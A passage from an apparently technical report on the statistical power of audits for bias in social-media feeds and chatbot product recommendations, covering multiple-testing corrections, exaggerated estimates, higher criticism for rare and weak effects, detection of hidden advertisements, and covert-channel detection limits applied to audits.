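Classifier errors matter less in long feeds if they are random. Random errors average out over 200 posts, and they shrink the differences between accounts by the same factor as the shift, so the minimum of 1,000 accounts does not change. In the example above, the requirement rises only from about 1,100 to 1,200 accounts per arm. But errors are often not random. If the classifier mislabels a viral post, it repeats the mistake in every feed that contains the post, and adding accounts does not correct it.

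Morosini and colleagues checked their political and polarising labels for the X audit against 200 hand-labelled tweets, but did not report sensitivity or specificity. The sample was too small to estimate either precisely for every type of post. If left-leaning posts were as common in the sample as in the Following feed, it contained only about 13.

### Testing many things at once

An auditor who tests many hypotheses needs a stricter threshold for each one, just as she does when she tests many users. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 18 tests, each result has to be significant at about the 0.28% level, so the auditor needs a difference of 2.99 standard errors instead of 1.96.

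If she plans for the correction, the sample she needs to detect the 1-point shift rises from 20,000 exposures per arm to about 37,000 with 18 tests. With 252 tests, the number of separate estimates for the personas in the X audit, it rises to about 53,000, so 14 times as many tests require only about 40% more data. If she instead applies the correction to a sample of 20,000 per arm planned for a single test, power falls from 80% to about 42% with 18 tests and about 18% with 252.

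The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Morosini and colleagues used, is more lenient when several effects are real. But if a platform has one weak bias and the other 17 effects are zero, the result for that bias has to meet nearly as strict a standard as Bonferroni's. An auditor who suspects a particular bias does better to name it as her main hypothesis before collecting the data and treat the other tests as exploratory.

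### What a published audit could have detected

Few audits report their power, but a reader can usually work it out from a confidence interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is the interval's full width divided by 3.92. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest bias the audit would detect with 80% power. The standard error from a well-analysed audit reflects correlation within accounts, so the reader doesn't have to guess r.

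In the X audit, a more urban location had an estimated effect of −0.70 points on the lift for left-leaning posts (interval −1.48 to +0.08) and −1.70 points on the lift for political posts (interval −3.86 to +0.46).

| | Left-leaning posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the interval, in points | 1.56 | 4.32 |
| Standard error | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Share of the Following feed | 6.5% | 38.0% |
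| Chance of detecting a 1-point effect | 71% | 15% |

Neither result was significant, but the audit would have missed a 1-point effect on political posts about 85% of the time. For left-leaning posts, the minimum detectable effect is more than twice the average difference between the two feeds, which was about 0.4 points.

The audit by Morosini and colleagues also fell short of its planned 1,120 accounts, because many failed X's verification checks at sign-up and only 826 ran. The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of accounts, so a similar audit would need about 7,900 accounts to detect a 1-point effect on political posts, and almost 800,000 to detect a 0.1-point effect.

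Correlation within accounts and uneven daily samples probably explain part of this. By a rough calculation, the variance of these estimates is two to five times what it would be if every exposure were independent. This is well below the factor of 10.95 in the earlier example, perhaps because the researchers compared two feeds from each account, which removes some of the differences between accounts.

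The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect an audit could reliably find. The interval is a better guide to which effects the audit has ruled out. For political posts, the interval excludes a rise of more than about half a point in more urban locations, but it does not exclude a fall of 3 points.

### Exaggerated and reversed results

When a weak audit produces a significant result, that result is likely to be misleading. In the comparison of two accounts with 100 posts each, a gap had to reach 11 posts to count as significant. If the true shift is one post in 100, every significant result overstates it at least elevenfold.

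Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A Type M error is an estimate with the wrong magnitude. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. The table shows both for a true rise from 15% to 16%, assuming independent exposures.

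| Exposures per arm | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 12 points | 29% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 3.9 points | 5% |
| 5,000 | 28% | 1.9 points | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 79% | 1.1 points | Almost none |

With 100 exposures per arm, more than a quarter of the significant results would indicate that the platform steers users away from politics when it steers them towards it. With 5,000 per arm, significant results would almost always have the right sign, but the estimated effect would be nearly double the true effect.

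The X audit's estimate that an older stated age adds 0.80 points to the lift for toxic posts could be exaggerated. Its standard error is 0.40, so the estimate is below the audit's minimum detectable effect of 1.1 points. It is also about 70% of the baseline lift, which seems large for an effect of stated age when the accounts' instructions are identical. If the true effect were 0.4 points, this test would detect it only 17% of the time, and significant estimates would average about 1 point, or 2.5 times the truth. If it were 0.2 points, significant estimates would exaggerate it almost fivefold on average, and about 9% of them would have the wrong sign.

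Exaggerated estimates can make later audits too small. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* notes that researchers often overestimate effect sizes when they calculate power. If an auditor plans a follow-up to detect a reported 1.9-point bias, she will collect fewer than 6,000 exposures per arm. If the true shift is 1 point, her follow-up has about a one-in-three chance of finding it, and she may wrongly conclude that the platform has fixed the problem.

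Gelman and Carlin recommend doing these calculations after a study as well as before it. The calculations require a plausible guess at the true effect. This guess should not come from the estimate being checked, since that would assume the estimate is not exaggerated. For an audit, it could come from a larger study of the same platform or from an experiment in which the company reported the effect of a known change.

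The problem comes from selecting the significant results. The average of all the estimates is close to the truth, so an auditor who publishes every estimate with its interval avoids most of this problem. Gelman takes a similar view in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), where he wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all.

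### Asking a chatbot the same question again

Audits of chatbots that recommend products have similar problems. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can lead it to recommend different brands. Auditors therefore ask each question several times per condition, for example five times about a gift for a husband and five times about one for a wife, and compare the answers.

Five runs are too few to detect a weak bias. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulates audits that ask one model the same question under two conditions and compare how many brands it names. The paper measures the difference between conditions with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the reverse probability. By convention, 0.33 is a medium effect and 0.474 a large one.

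| Effect | Power with 5 runs per condition | Power with 10 runs | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.08 | More than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.32 | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.43 to 0.63 | 15 to 25 |

The power figures are for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the answers. The ranges cover different assumptions about how many brands the model names, and the last column also covers a second test. With three runs per condition, the Mann–Whitney test cannot detect even a strong bias. There are only 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 2/20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

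These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, from September 2026, gave power values of 0.44 and 0.23 for five runs, but no code in the project's repositories computes those values. Some of its other results came from synthetic data instead of the real answers. Żatuchin is also the chief executive of Rankfor.AI, a company whose product uses the method. The new figures for large effects are easy to check, however. For bell-shaped data, a Cliff's delta of 0.474 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and the standard formula for comparing two averages gives about 20 runs per condition for a difference of that size.

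Power was somewhat higher with real answers. Żatuchin drew small samples from another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered 62 political questions 100 times under each of several personas. For effects above 0.474, the median power was 0.43 with five runs and 0.80 with ten. Power was probably higher here because the set includes effects well above 0.474.

Combining questions makes a bias much easier to detect. In a simulation that pooled eight questions and three models, five runs of each gave a power of 0.97 for a medium effect. Żatuchin treats this figure as an upper bound. The simulation appears to apply the same effect to every question and model, whereas a real chatbot might favour a brand in answers about laptops but not phones.

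An auditor who wants to generalise beyond her own questions needs many of them, for the same reason that she needs many accounts. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, with 250 questions, 84% of the variation in the log-transformed number of brands came from differences between combinations of model and question. With an r of 0.84, she learns little more about the average question from five runs of one question than from a single run. Asking the same questions in both conditions removes much of this variation, but if the effect varies between questions, their number still limits how well she can measure it.

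*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's recommendations change when users describe themselves differently. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, collected 2,000 answers. The study is limited because those answers came from only eight questions for each of two OpenAI configurations and four for an Anthropic model. When the persona changed, the overlap between lists of brands fell by 0.12 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

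The researchers resampled whole questions to calculate their intervals, which therefore reflect the small number of questions. The intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 0.04 for the OpenAI configurations and 0.08 for the Anthropic model. With only four questions, the factor of 2.8 should be about 4.2, which raises the second figure to 0.11. The observed effects are larger than this, so the audit was adequate for detecting a strong effect. Running the same questions more times would have done little to help detect a weak one.

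Labelling errors can be severe here too. Żatuchin's original software counted the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it searched for the letters even inside words such as "they". The corrected count was 437. If that is right, the original method wrongly flagged about three quarters of the answers that did not mention EY. An auditor using it would need about 26 times as many answers as one with accurate labels to detect a small change in how often the chatbot names the firm, even if the method never missed a real mention.

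Chatbots are easier to audit than feeds in one respect. If a chatbot keeps no memory of earlier queries and the company does not change the model during the audit, separate answers to one question are nearly independent, so the auditor does not need a thousand accounts. At Żatuchin's assumed price of half a cent per query, detecting a rise from 15% to 16% in how often one model names a brand in answer to one question would cost about $200, and detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points would cost about $20,000.

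## Evenly spread, concentrated and cancelling bias

The sample sizes in the previous section are for detecting a shift in an average. An auditor can also test whether accounts differ more than chance would explain, or whether any single account looks extreme. Two biases that add the same number of exposures can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, and the best test depends on how the bias is spread across accounts.

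### Four patterns and three tests

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 accounts, each with a matched control, and records 100 posts from every account. She subtracts the control's share of political posts from the account's own share, then divides by the standard error of that difference, which is about 5 percentage points if 15% of posts are political. Without steering, the resulting scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Consider four patterns of steering:

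- (a) Every account's score rises by 0.02, which means one extra political post in 1,000.
- (b) The scores of 100 accounts rise by 2, or 10 extra posts in 100.
- (c) The scores of 20 accounts rise by 10, or 50 extra posts in 100.
- (d) The scores of 50 accounts rise by 2, and those of another 50 fall by 2.

The first three patterns each add about 1,000 political posts to the million in the audit. The fourth adds none overall.

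A test of the mean uses the average score, which has a standard error of 0.01. A sum-of-squares test adds up the squared scores. By chance the total is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141, and a shift of 2 in one account's score, in either direction, adds 4 on average. The third test uses only the largest absolute score, which, with 10,000 accounts, exceeds 4.56 by chance in 5% of audits.

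The table gives the average signal size for the first two tests and the power of all three at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Pattern | Mean | Sum of squares | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 10,000 accounts, +0.02 | 2.0 standard errors (52%) | 0.03 standard deviations (5%) | 5% |
| (b) 100 accounts, +2 | 2.0 (52%) | 2.8 (87%) | 44% |
| (c) 20 accounts, +10 | 2.0 (52%) | 14 (almost 100%) | Almost 100% |
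| (d) 50 accounts, +2; 50 accounts, −2 | 0 (5%) | 2.8 (87%) | 44% |

The test of the mean cannot distinguish the first three patterns from one another, and it cannot detect the fourth. The other two tests are useless against the evenly spread bias because their power is no higher than the false-alarm rate. Only a larger audit would help there, and the test of the mean would need about 20,000 accounts to reach 80% power.

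An auditor who doesn't know the pattern can cover all four by running all three tests with a Bonferroni correction, at a fairly small loss of power. The power of the test of the mean against (a) falls from 52% to 35%, and the power of the sum-of-squares test against (b) and (d) falls from 87% to about 75%.

### Bias that is both spread out and cancelling

None of the three tests would detect a bias that raised half of the scores by 0.02 and lowered the other half by 0.02. The average would not move, and the sum of squares would rise by only 4. Each shift would have to be about 0.19 for the sum-of-squares test to have 80% power, whereas 0.028 is enough for the test of the mean when all the accounts move in the same direction.

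Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) proved in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that if at least about √n of n accounts are affected in unpredictable directions, the sum-of-squares test is essentially the best available when n is large.

Cancelling bias is much easier to detect if the auditor can predict its directions. Suppose the platform raises the scores of left-leaning accounts by 0.02 and lowers those of right-leaning accounts by the same amount. The difference between the two groups' averages is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.02, so the signal is again 2.0 standard errors. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which groups a platform might treat in opposite ways.

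The joint tests in the X audit, which found evidence of effects that the pooled estimates had missed, are sum-of-squares tests. They don't require guessing the directions of the effects, but the effects must be larger to be detected.

### Rare and weak effects

Between the evenly spread bias and the blatant one there are cases in which few accounts are affected and none of them stands out. Statisticians call these effects rare and weak. The standard model, as Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, set it out, has two possibilities:

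- No bias: every score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Bias: each score comes from that distribution with probability 1 − ε, and from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1 with probability ε.

The auditor knows neither ε, the fraction of accounts affected, nor μ, the size of the shift, nor which accounts are affected. To study how rarity trades off against strength, write

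ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r × log n)

where n is the number of accounts and log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means fewer affected accounts, and a larger r means a stronger shift. The largest of n chance scores is roughly √(2 log n), so when r is below 1 the shift is smaller than the largest chance score. When β is above ½, fewer than √n accounts are affected, too few to move the average noticeably.

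The statistician Yuri Ingster proved that there is a sharp limit, the detection boundary:

ρ(β) = β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

If r is above ρ(β), the best test makes almost no errors once n is large enough, but if r is below it, no test does much better than guessing. A test based on the largest score reaches this limit only when β is at least ¾. For smaller β, it needs r to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))², which is higher than the limit of β − ½. Donoho and Jin show that the Benjamini–Hochberg correction has the same weakness when an auditor uses it to decide whether there is any bias.

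The table converts these formulas into shifts for an audit of a million accounts.

| Affected accounts | β | Limit for any test | Limit for the largest score | Limit for identifying the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 251 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Even for an audit of this size, detection is harder than the limits suggest, because the theory describes what happens as n grows without bound. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample size can become enormous near the boundary. In one of their calculations, about 100,000 of 10 billion scores have a shift of 1.5. This case is well inside the detectable region, but the expected signal is slightly smaller than what chance produces.

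### Higher criticism

The best test for a known ε and μ compares the likelihood of the data with and without the bias, but an auditor rarely knows either value. Donoho and Jin's solution came from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in his lecture notes in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested a second-level test, which he called higher criticism, of whether there are too many significant results overall:

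HC = √N × (fraction significant at 5% − 0.05) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95)

Here N is the number of tests. The psychologist's score is −0.43. Tukey regarded a score of about 2 or more as evidence of a real effect. In the X audit, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, which gives a score of 3.9. That score overstates the evidence because the estimates share accounts and so are not independent.

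The 5% level is arbitrary. If few accounts are affected, a stricter level may separate them from the noise much better. Donoho and Jin therefore calculate the score at every level and take the highest. In practice the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ to p_N, and finds the maximum over i of

√N × (i/N − pᵢ) ÷ √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

Taking a maximum over many levels makes high scores more likely by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than 2. Leaving out p-values below 1/N also helps, because a single very small p-value can otherwise produce a huge score by chance. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations with this restriction, in which the 5% threshold was 3.22 for 5,000 tests and 3.26 for 25,000.

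In pattern (b), suppose the auditor looks only for upward shifts. By chance, 13.5 of 10,000 scores would exceed 3, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The bias raises the expected number to about 29, which gives a higher-criticism score of 4.3. At a cut-off of 2, which half of the affected accounts exceed, the score would be only 3.2, because about 225 unaffected accounts exceed it too. In theory, the most informative cut-off for fairly weak shifts is about twice the shift. Few affected accounts score that high, but as the cut-off rises, the share of unaffected accounts above it falls even faster.

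Higher criticism has no clear advantage over the sum of squares in this example, because 100 is √10,000, the border at which rare effects begin. It has an advantage when effects are rarer. Suppose 250 of a million accounts have a shift of 2.7, and the auditor looks for upward shifts. The test of the mean has about 17% power, the sum of squares 36%, the largest score 68% and higher criticism at least 80%. At a shift of 1.7, the theoretical limit, higher criticism would probably fail, since the best cut-off gives an expected score of only about 0.7.

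In the limit of many tests, higher criticism detects every rare effect above the boundary, even when ε and μ are unknown. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended this result to many non-normal distributions, which matters for audits because scores based on counts of posts are only roughly normal. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017) shows that higher criticism has no power in the limit exactly on the boundary. The Berk–Jones test, a closely related test based on likelihood ratios, has the same boundary and appears to do better in samples of realistic size, according to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019).

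### Detecting a bias without finding the accounts

In the audit of a million accounts, about 26 scores would exceed 4.25, compared with about 11 expected by chance alone, which is strong evidence of a bias. But about 11 of those 26 accounts are unaffected, and about 235 of the 250 affected accounts score below 4.25. The auditor can therefore detect that the platform is steering some feeds without being able to reliably identify which accounts are affected.

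Identifying the affected accounts requires a much stronger shift than detecting the bias. About n^(1−β) accounts are affected, and about n^(1−q) unaffected accounts score above √(2q log n) by chance. The affected accounts outnumber these false positives only if q is larger than β, and most affected accounts score above the cut-off only if r is larger than q. So r must exceed β, which gives the last column of the earlier table. With 250 affected accounts in a million, an auditor can detect a shift of 2.7 fairly reliably but needs a shift of more than 4 to identify most of the affected accounts.

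Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that in part of the detectable region the smallest p-values mostly belong to unaffected cases, so an investigator who followed up the most suspicious accounts would mostly be examining unaffected ones.

This limits what an auditor can do with a positive result. A regulator may want to see examples or ask the company about particular accounts, and a harmed user may want to know whether her account was steered. More data on the same accounts would make each shift larger relative to the noise, but only if the platform keeps steering those accounts. One of Donoho and Jin's motivating examples is covert communication that uses a few radio frequencies and changes them at random, so no single frequency gives a clear signal. A platform that steered different accounts every day would present the same difficulty.

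### Getting the noise right

All of these tests compare the scores with what chance would produce, so a mistake about the noise can look like steering. The sum-of-squares test is especially sensitive to this. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.02 instead of 1, the total rises by about 404, slightly more than in pattern (b). An auditor who underestimated the noise by 2% would wrongly find bias in most of her audits of a neutral platform. The number of scores above 3 would rise only from 13.5 to about 16.

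An auditor can measure the noise with twin accounts, but the measurement has its own uncertainty. If the auditor estimates the chance total from 10,000 independent pairs of twins, the signal in pattern (b) falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 2.0.

In genetics, researchers often rescale their scores so that the average is zero and the standard deviation is 1. Donoho and Jin did this in their later paper with data on 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients, and obtained a higher-criticism score of 6.1. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal, independent scores, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the data to see what chance would produce. An auditor can similarly shuffle the labels within each matched pair. But if she subtracts the average score, she removes an evenly spread bias along with the measurement error.

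She may have no choice if there is no trustworthy baseline. Without one, a bias affecting a sizeable minority of accounts also becomes harder to detect, because the only remaining evidence is that the scores do not all share one average. If 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are affected, the results in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) imply that the smallest detectable shift rises from around 0.1 to around 0.3, ignoring constant factors.

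Another approach is to assume only that the noise is symmetric and look for an excess of high scores over low ones. Donoho and Jin's review mentions tests of this kind. These tests would miss pattern (d), which is also symmetric.

Correlated scores can also produce a cluster of high scores without any steering, for example when one viral post reaches many accounts and raises all their scores together. Ordinary higher criticism can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated, and the improved versions need a good estimate of the correlations.

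### Hidden advertisements

The tests so far give each account one score and examine how the scores are distributed. A bias that is spread thinly over accounts may still be concentrated on a few items, in which case counting by item is better. Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues designed a detector for this case in *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (2015).

In their model, a recommender system secretly keeps a small pool of unlabeled advertisements. With some probability, the ad rate, it recommends an item from the pool, and otherwise it may behave like an honest system. An honest system never gives an item a higher chance of selection than one it predicts the user would like more, but its predictions contain errors, and it also recommends some random items to learn her tastes. A single user who receives a poor recommendation therefore cannot tell whether it was an advertisement or an honest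 mistake.

Comparing average satisfaction doesn't solve this. Krishnasamy and colleagues simulated a test that classifies a system as biased if its recommendations have a low average rating. On a scale from 0 to 10, a cut-off of around 3 worked best when the system chose 10% of its recommendations at random. With the same cut-off, the test wrongly classified an honest system as biased when the system chose 20% at random. Advertisements and random exploration both lower the average, and an outsider doesn't know how much a company explores.

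Random mistakes scatter over thousands of items, while advertisements recur. In each round of the proposed procedure, every participating user gets one new recommendation and reports only whether she is satisfied with it. For each item, the auditor counts the participants who have been dissatisfied with it. After t rounds she adds up the t largest counts and declares a bias if the total reaches a threshold. Otherwise she runs another round. She includes one more count each round because she doesn't know how many advertisements there are.

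One of the simulations used ratings of 8,728 phones and accessories from Amazon, with 100 participants, 8 advertisements and an ad rate of 45%. After eight rounds, the participants had received 800 recommendations, about 360 of them advertisements, so each advertisement had reached about 45 people. An honest system that made 10% of its recommendations at random would make 80 random ones in the 800, nearly all for different products. The threshold was about 220, far above what random exploration could produce, to allow for an honest system also making the same mistake for several users. The detector found the bias after eight rounds, or about 15 with a stricter threshold that protects better against false alarms.

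#### How low an ad rate it can detect

Krishnasamy and colleagues prove that, for n participants and m items, the detector's probability of success approaches 1 as m grows if the ad rate is of a higher order than log(m)/n and some other conditions hold. With 10,000 items, log(m)/n is about 9% for 100 participants and 0.09% for 10,000, ignoring constants. With a hundred times as many participants, the detector could thus find an ad rate a hundred times lower, whereas an auditor testing an average needs a hundred times as much data to detect a shift ten times smaller. The number of items matters much less than the number of participants, since going from 10,000 items to a million raises log(m) by only 50%.

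But the other conditions can matter more. The ad rate must also be well above a level roughly equal to the number of advertisements divided by the number of items that suit a typical user, since an honest system with few good items will repeat some bad ones. The Amazon example had 8 advertisements and about 80 suitable products per user, so this level is about 10%. The formula for the less strict threshold implies that increasing the participants from 100 to 10,000 lowers the ad rate needed after eight rounds from about 28% to about 12%, even if nobody likes any of the advertisements.

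The pool of advertisements must also be small. In the Amazon simulations, the detector worked with up to about 25 advertisements at an ad rate of 45%. A platform that promoted thousands of items from favoured sellers would go undetected unless the auditor knew to group the items by seller. Most of the advertisements must also be unwelcome, because those that users like look the same as good recommendations. The detector would therefore miss a search engine that ranked its own adequate health page above a competitor's.

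The model also makes the auditor's task easier by assuming that an honest system's errors are independent across users. A real recommender uses one model for everyone and may overrate the same mediocre product for thousands of people. That product would recur among the dissatisfied users much as an advertisement does. The simulation results are encouraging, but most of the simulations used ad rates of 35% to 45%, which are too high to count as weak steering.

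### Averaged fairness metrics

Some measures of fairness average over many rankings on purpose. Only one item can be first in a list, so two equally good items cannot get equal attention from a single ranking. *Equity of Attention* (2018) therefore proposes measuring the attention each item accumulates over a series of rankings, which would let a system be fair by alternating which item comes first.

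Such averages can hide the cancelling bias in pattern (d), and researchers reported in 2023 that an averaged fairness metric can miss a manipulated search ranking. Suppose two equally good hotels each appear first in 500 of 1,000 searches. If the platform puts one first for users about to book and the other first for users who are only browsing, both hotels get equal attention overall, but the first gets most of the bookings. An auditor who splits the searches by type will see this, but she has to think of that split, and every further split leaves fewer searches in each group.

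## The covert-channel limit applied to audits

The sample sizes given so far are for particular tests, and a better test might detect a weaker bias. A covert channel is a signal hidden in ordinary noise so that an observer cannot reliably detect it, and engineers who study these channels have worked out detection limits that apply to any test. Weak distributed steering is also a small systematic shift within much larger random variation, so similar mathematics should limit what an auditor can find.

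### The square root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a radio transmitter, Alice, who wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Encryption alone doesn't help, because Willie isn't trying to read the message. Alice can send a signal at n moments, called channel uses, and Bob and Willie each receive it mixed with random noise. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook. Willie knows how they constructed the codebook and how strongly Alice transmits, but not what the codebook contains.

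For weak signals, halving Alice's power halves the information carried by each use of the channel but cuts Willie's evidence that she is transmitting to a quarter. His evidence over n uses is proportional to n × power², so Alice can hold it constant by lowering her power in proportion to 1/√n. The total information she sends is proportional to n × power, so it grows in proportion to √n.

Under the square root law, Alice can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while remaining hard to detect. If she sends many more than that, then as n grows, either Willie detects her almost every time or Bob cannot decode the message reliably. Suppose Alice wants Willie's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection to add up to at least 0.9, and Bob's noise is as strong as Willie's. With an ideal code, the formulas give about 200 bits in a million uses and about 2,000 in 100 million.

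If Alice sends too much, Willie can catch her with a simple detector. In the proof, he averages the squares of his readings and compares the result with a threshold, which is essentially the sum-of-squares test from the previous section.

### Hidden messages in photographs

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object, such as a photograph. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a criminal who spreads secret data over some of the N photographs on his hard disk. A warden has a detector that estimates how much hidden data each photograph contains. The estimates are too noisy to show whether a single photograph contains hidden data, so the warden combines the estimates.

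Ker analysed three ways to combine the estimates for individual photographs. In the simplest, the warden counts the photographs with a positive estimate. If nothing is hidden, about half will be positive by chance, so this is the same problem as an audit with a known 50% baseline. The other two methods use the average estimate and a likelihood ratio. With all three, the amount of data the criminal can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows as √N if the detector's errors have a finite variance.

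Ker's experiments with 14,000 photographs fit this well. Detection was unreliable when the hidden data took up 1% of the total capacity of 10 photographs, 0.3% of 100 or 0.1% of 1,000. In all three cases, the fraction times √N was about 0.03. In the two cases where the product was about 0.01, the warden could not detect anything. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with the law for single images of different sizes, using three hiding methods and four detection methods.

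The finite-variance requirement matters in practice. The errors in Ker's photographs fitted a distribution with infinite variance. For that distribution, his formula implies that the amount of data that can be hidden from a warden who averages grows as about N^0.62. An auditor who measures shares of exposures avoids this problem because a share cannot exceed 100%. An auditor who averages view counts may face a similar problem because a few viral posts can dominate the average.

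### The limit for any test

Neither Ker nor Bash and colleagues discuss ranking systems, so applying their results to audits is an inference. They ask how much a sender can hide, while an auditor asks the reverse question of how large a bias could still be present if an audit finds nothing.

An auditor who ignores the data and always declares that there is no bias has a false-alarm probability of 0 and a missed-detection probability of 1. If she tosses a coin, both are ½. Either way they add up to 1, so a test whose error probabilities add up to nearly 1 is hardly better than chance. For the best possible test,

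false alarm + missed detection = 1 − V

Here V is the total variation distance, introduced earlier for single posts, between the distributions of the whole sample with and without the bias. It is awkward to calculate for thousands of exposures because it does not simply add up from one exposure to the next. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, does add up. For two distributions P and Q, it is

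D(P‖Q) = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + …

This measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly an average observation drawn from P favours P over Q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and n independent observations have n times the relative entropy of one. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit on V:

V ≤ √(D ÷ 2)

Suppose a neutral system would show left-leaning and right-leaning posts equally often, and the platform raises the right-leaning share to 50% plus d. For one exposure,

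D = ½ ln(0.5 ÷ (0.5 + d)) + ½ ln(0.5 ÷ (0.5 − d)) ≈ 2d²

For n independent exposures, D is about 2nd², so V is at most about d√n, and

false alarm + missed detection ≥ 1 − d√n

If d is 0.1/√n, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection add up to at least 0.9. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test can detect the bias more than 15% of the time. A clean result would occur at least 85% of the time with the bias and 95% of the time without it, so it is very weak evidence that there is no bias.

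Prior suspicion doesn't remove this limit. If a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the platform is biased, she would be right 70% of the time by always declaring it neutral. With the best test for a bias of 0.1/√n, she would be right at most 77% of the time, by a version of the bound that Bash and colleagues prove for this situation.

Pinsker's inequality is only a rough bound, as *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) notes for radio. The table compares this bound with the performance of the best test for an auditor who knows the size and direction of the possible bias.

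| d × √n | Lower limit on the sum of the errors, from Pinsker's inequality | Sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | No limit | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | No limit | 0.05 |

The inequality is fairly accurate for very weak biases but gives no information once d√n reaches 1. Yu and colleagues also show that Willie's best test becomes useless as n grows if Alice's power falls faster than 1/√n, and almost perfect if it falls more slowly. The same threshold applies to d in an audit.

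The limit depends somewhat on the baseline. If the neutral share is p instead of 50%, V is at most about d√n ÷ (2√(p(1 − p))). With a baseline of 15%, an error sum of 0.9 corresponds to a bias of about 0.07/√n, compared with 0.1/√n at 50%.

### A system with one billion exposures

Suppose a platform serves one billion exposures, and the neutral share of right-leaning posts is 50%. The platform then replaces some left-leaning posts with right-leaning ones, changing a small fraction d of all posts. The table assumes that the auditor sees a random sample and that exposures are independent. Its third column gives the number of altered exposures at which no test does much better than chance, and the last column gives the number that the standard test would detect with 80% power.

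| Exposures the auditor sees | Bias of 0.1/√n, in points | Altered exposures, nearly undetectable | Altered exposures, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 14,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0003 | 3,000 | 44,000 |

In the first row, the bias adds an average of 10 right-leaning posts to a sample of 10,000, but the number of such posts varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50. In the last row, the bias adds about 3,000 posts, and the standard deviation is about 16,000. Even the complete record is noisy, because a neutral system that picks each type of post with equal probability would almost never produce exactly 500 million of each.

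The figures in the third column are minimums, and a real audit that finds no bias usually can't rule out a much larger one. If exactly half of 10,000 sampled posts are right-leaning, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point on each side, so the auditor can't rule out a bias of up to about 10 million exposures in a billion. The X audit by Morosini and colleagues was even further from the limit. Its minimum detectable effect of a more urban location on political posts was 3.1 points, or 31 million exposures in a billion.

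These limits apply to a bias spread evenly over exposures. The tests in the previous section can much more easily find a concentrated bias that adds the same number of exposures.

#### Seeing only a sample

Willie observes all n uses of the channel, so the amount that Alice can hide from him grows only as √n. An auditor usually sees n exposures out of a much larger total, N, and the platform can apply the same small shift to all of them. The number of nearly undetectable altered exposures is therefore

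0.1 × N ÷ √n

An auditor who saw all N exposures would face a limit of 0.1 × √N. Seeing only a sample of n exposures makes the limit worse by a factor of √(N ÷ n), which is about 316 for an auditor who sees 10,000 exposures out of a billion.

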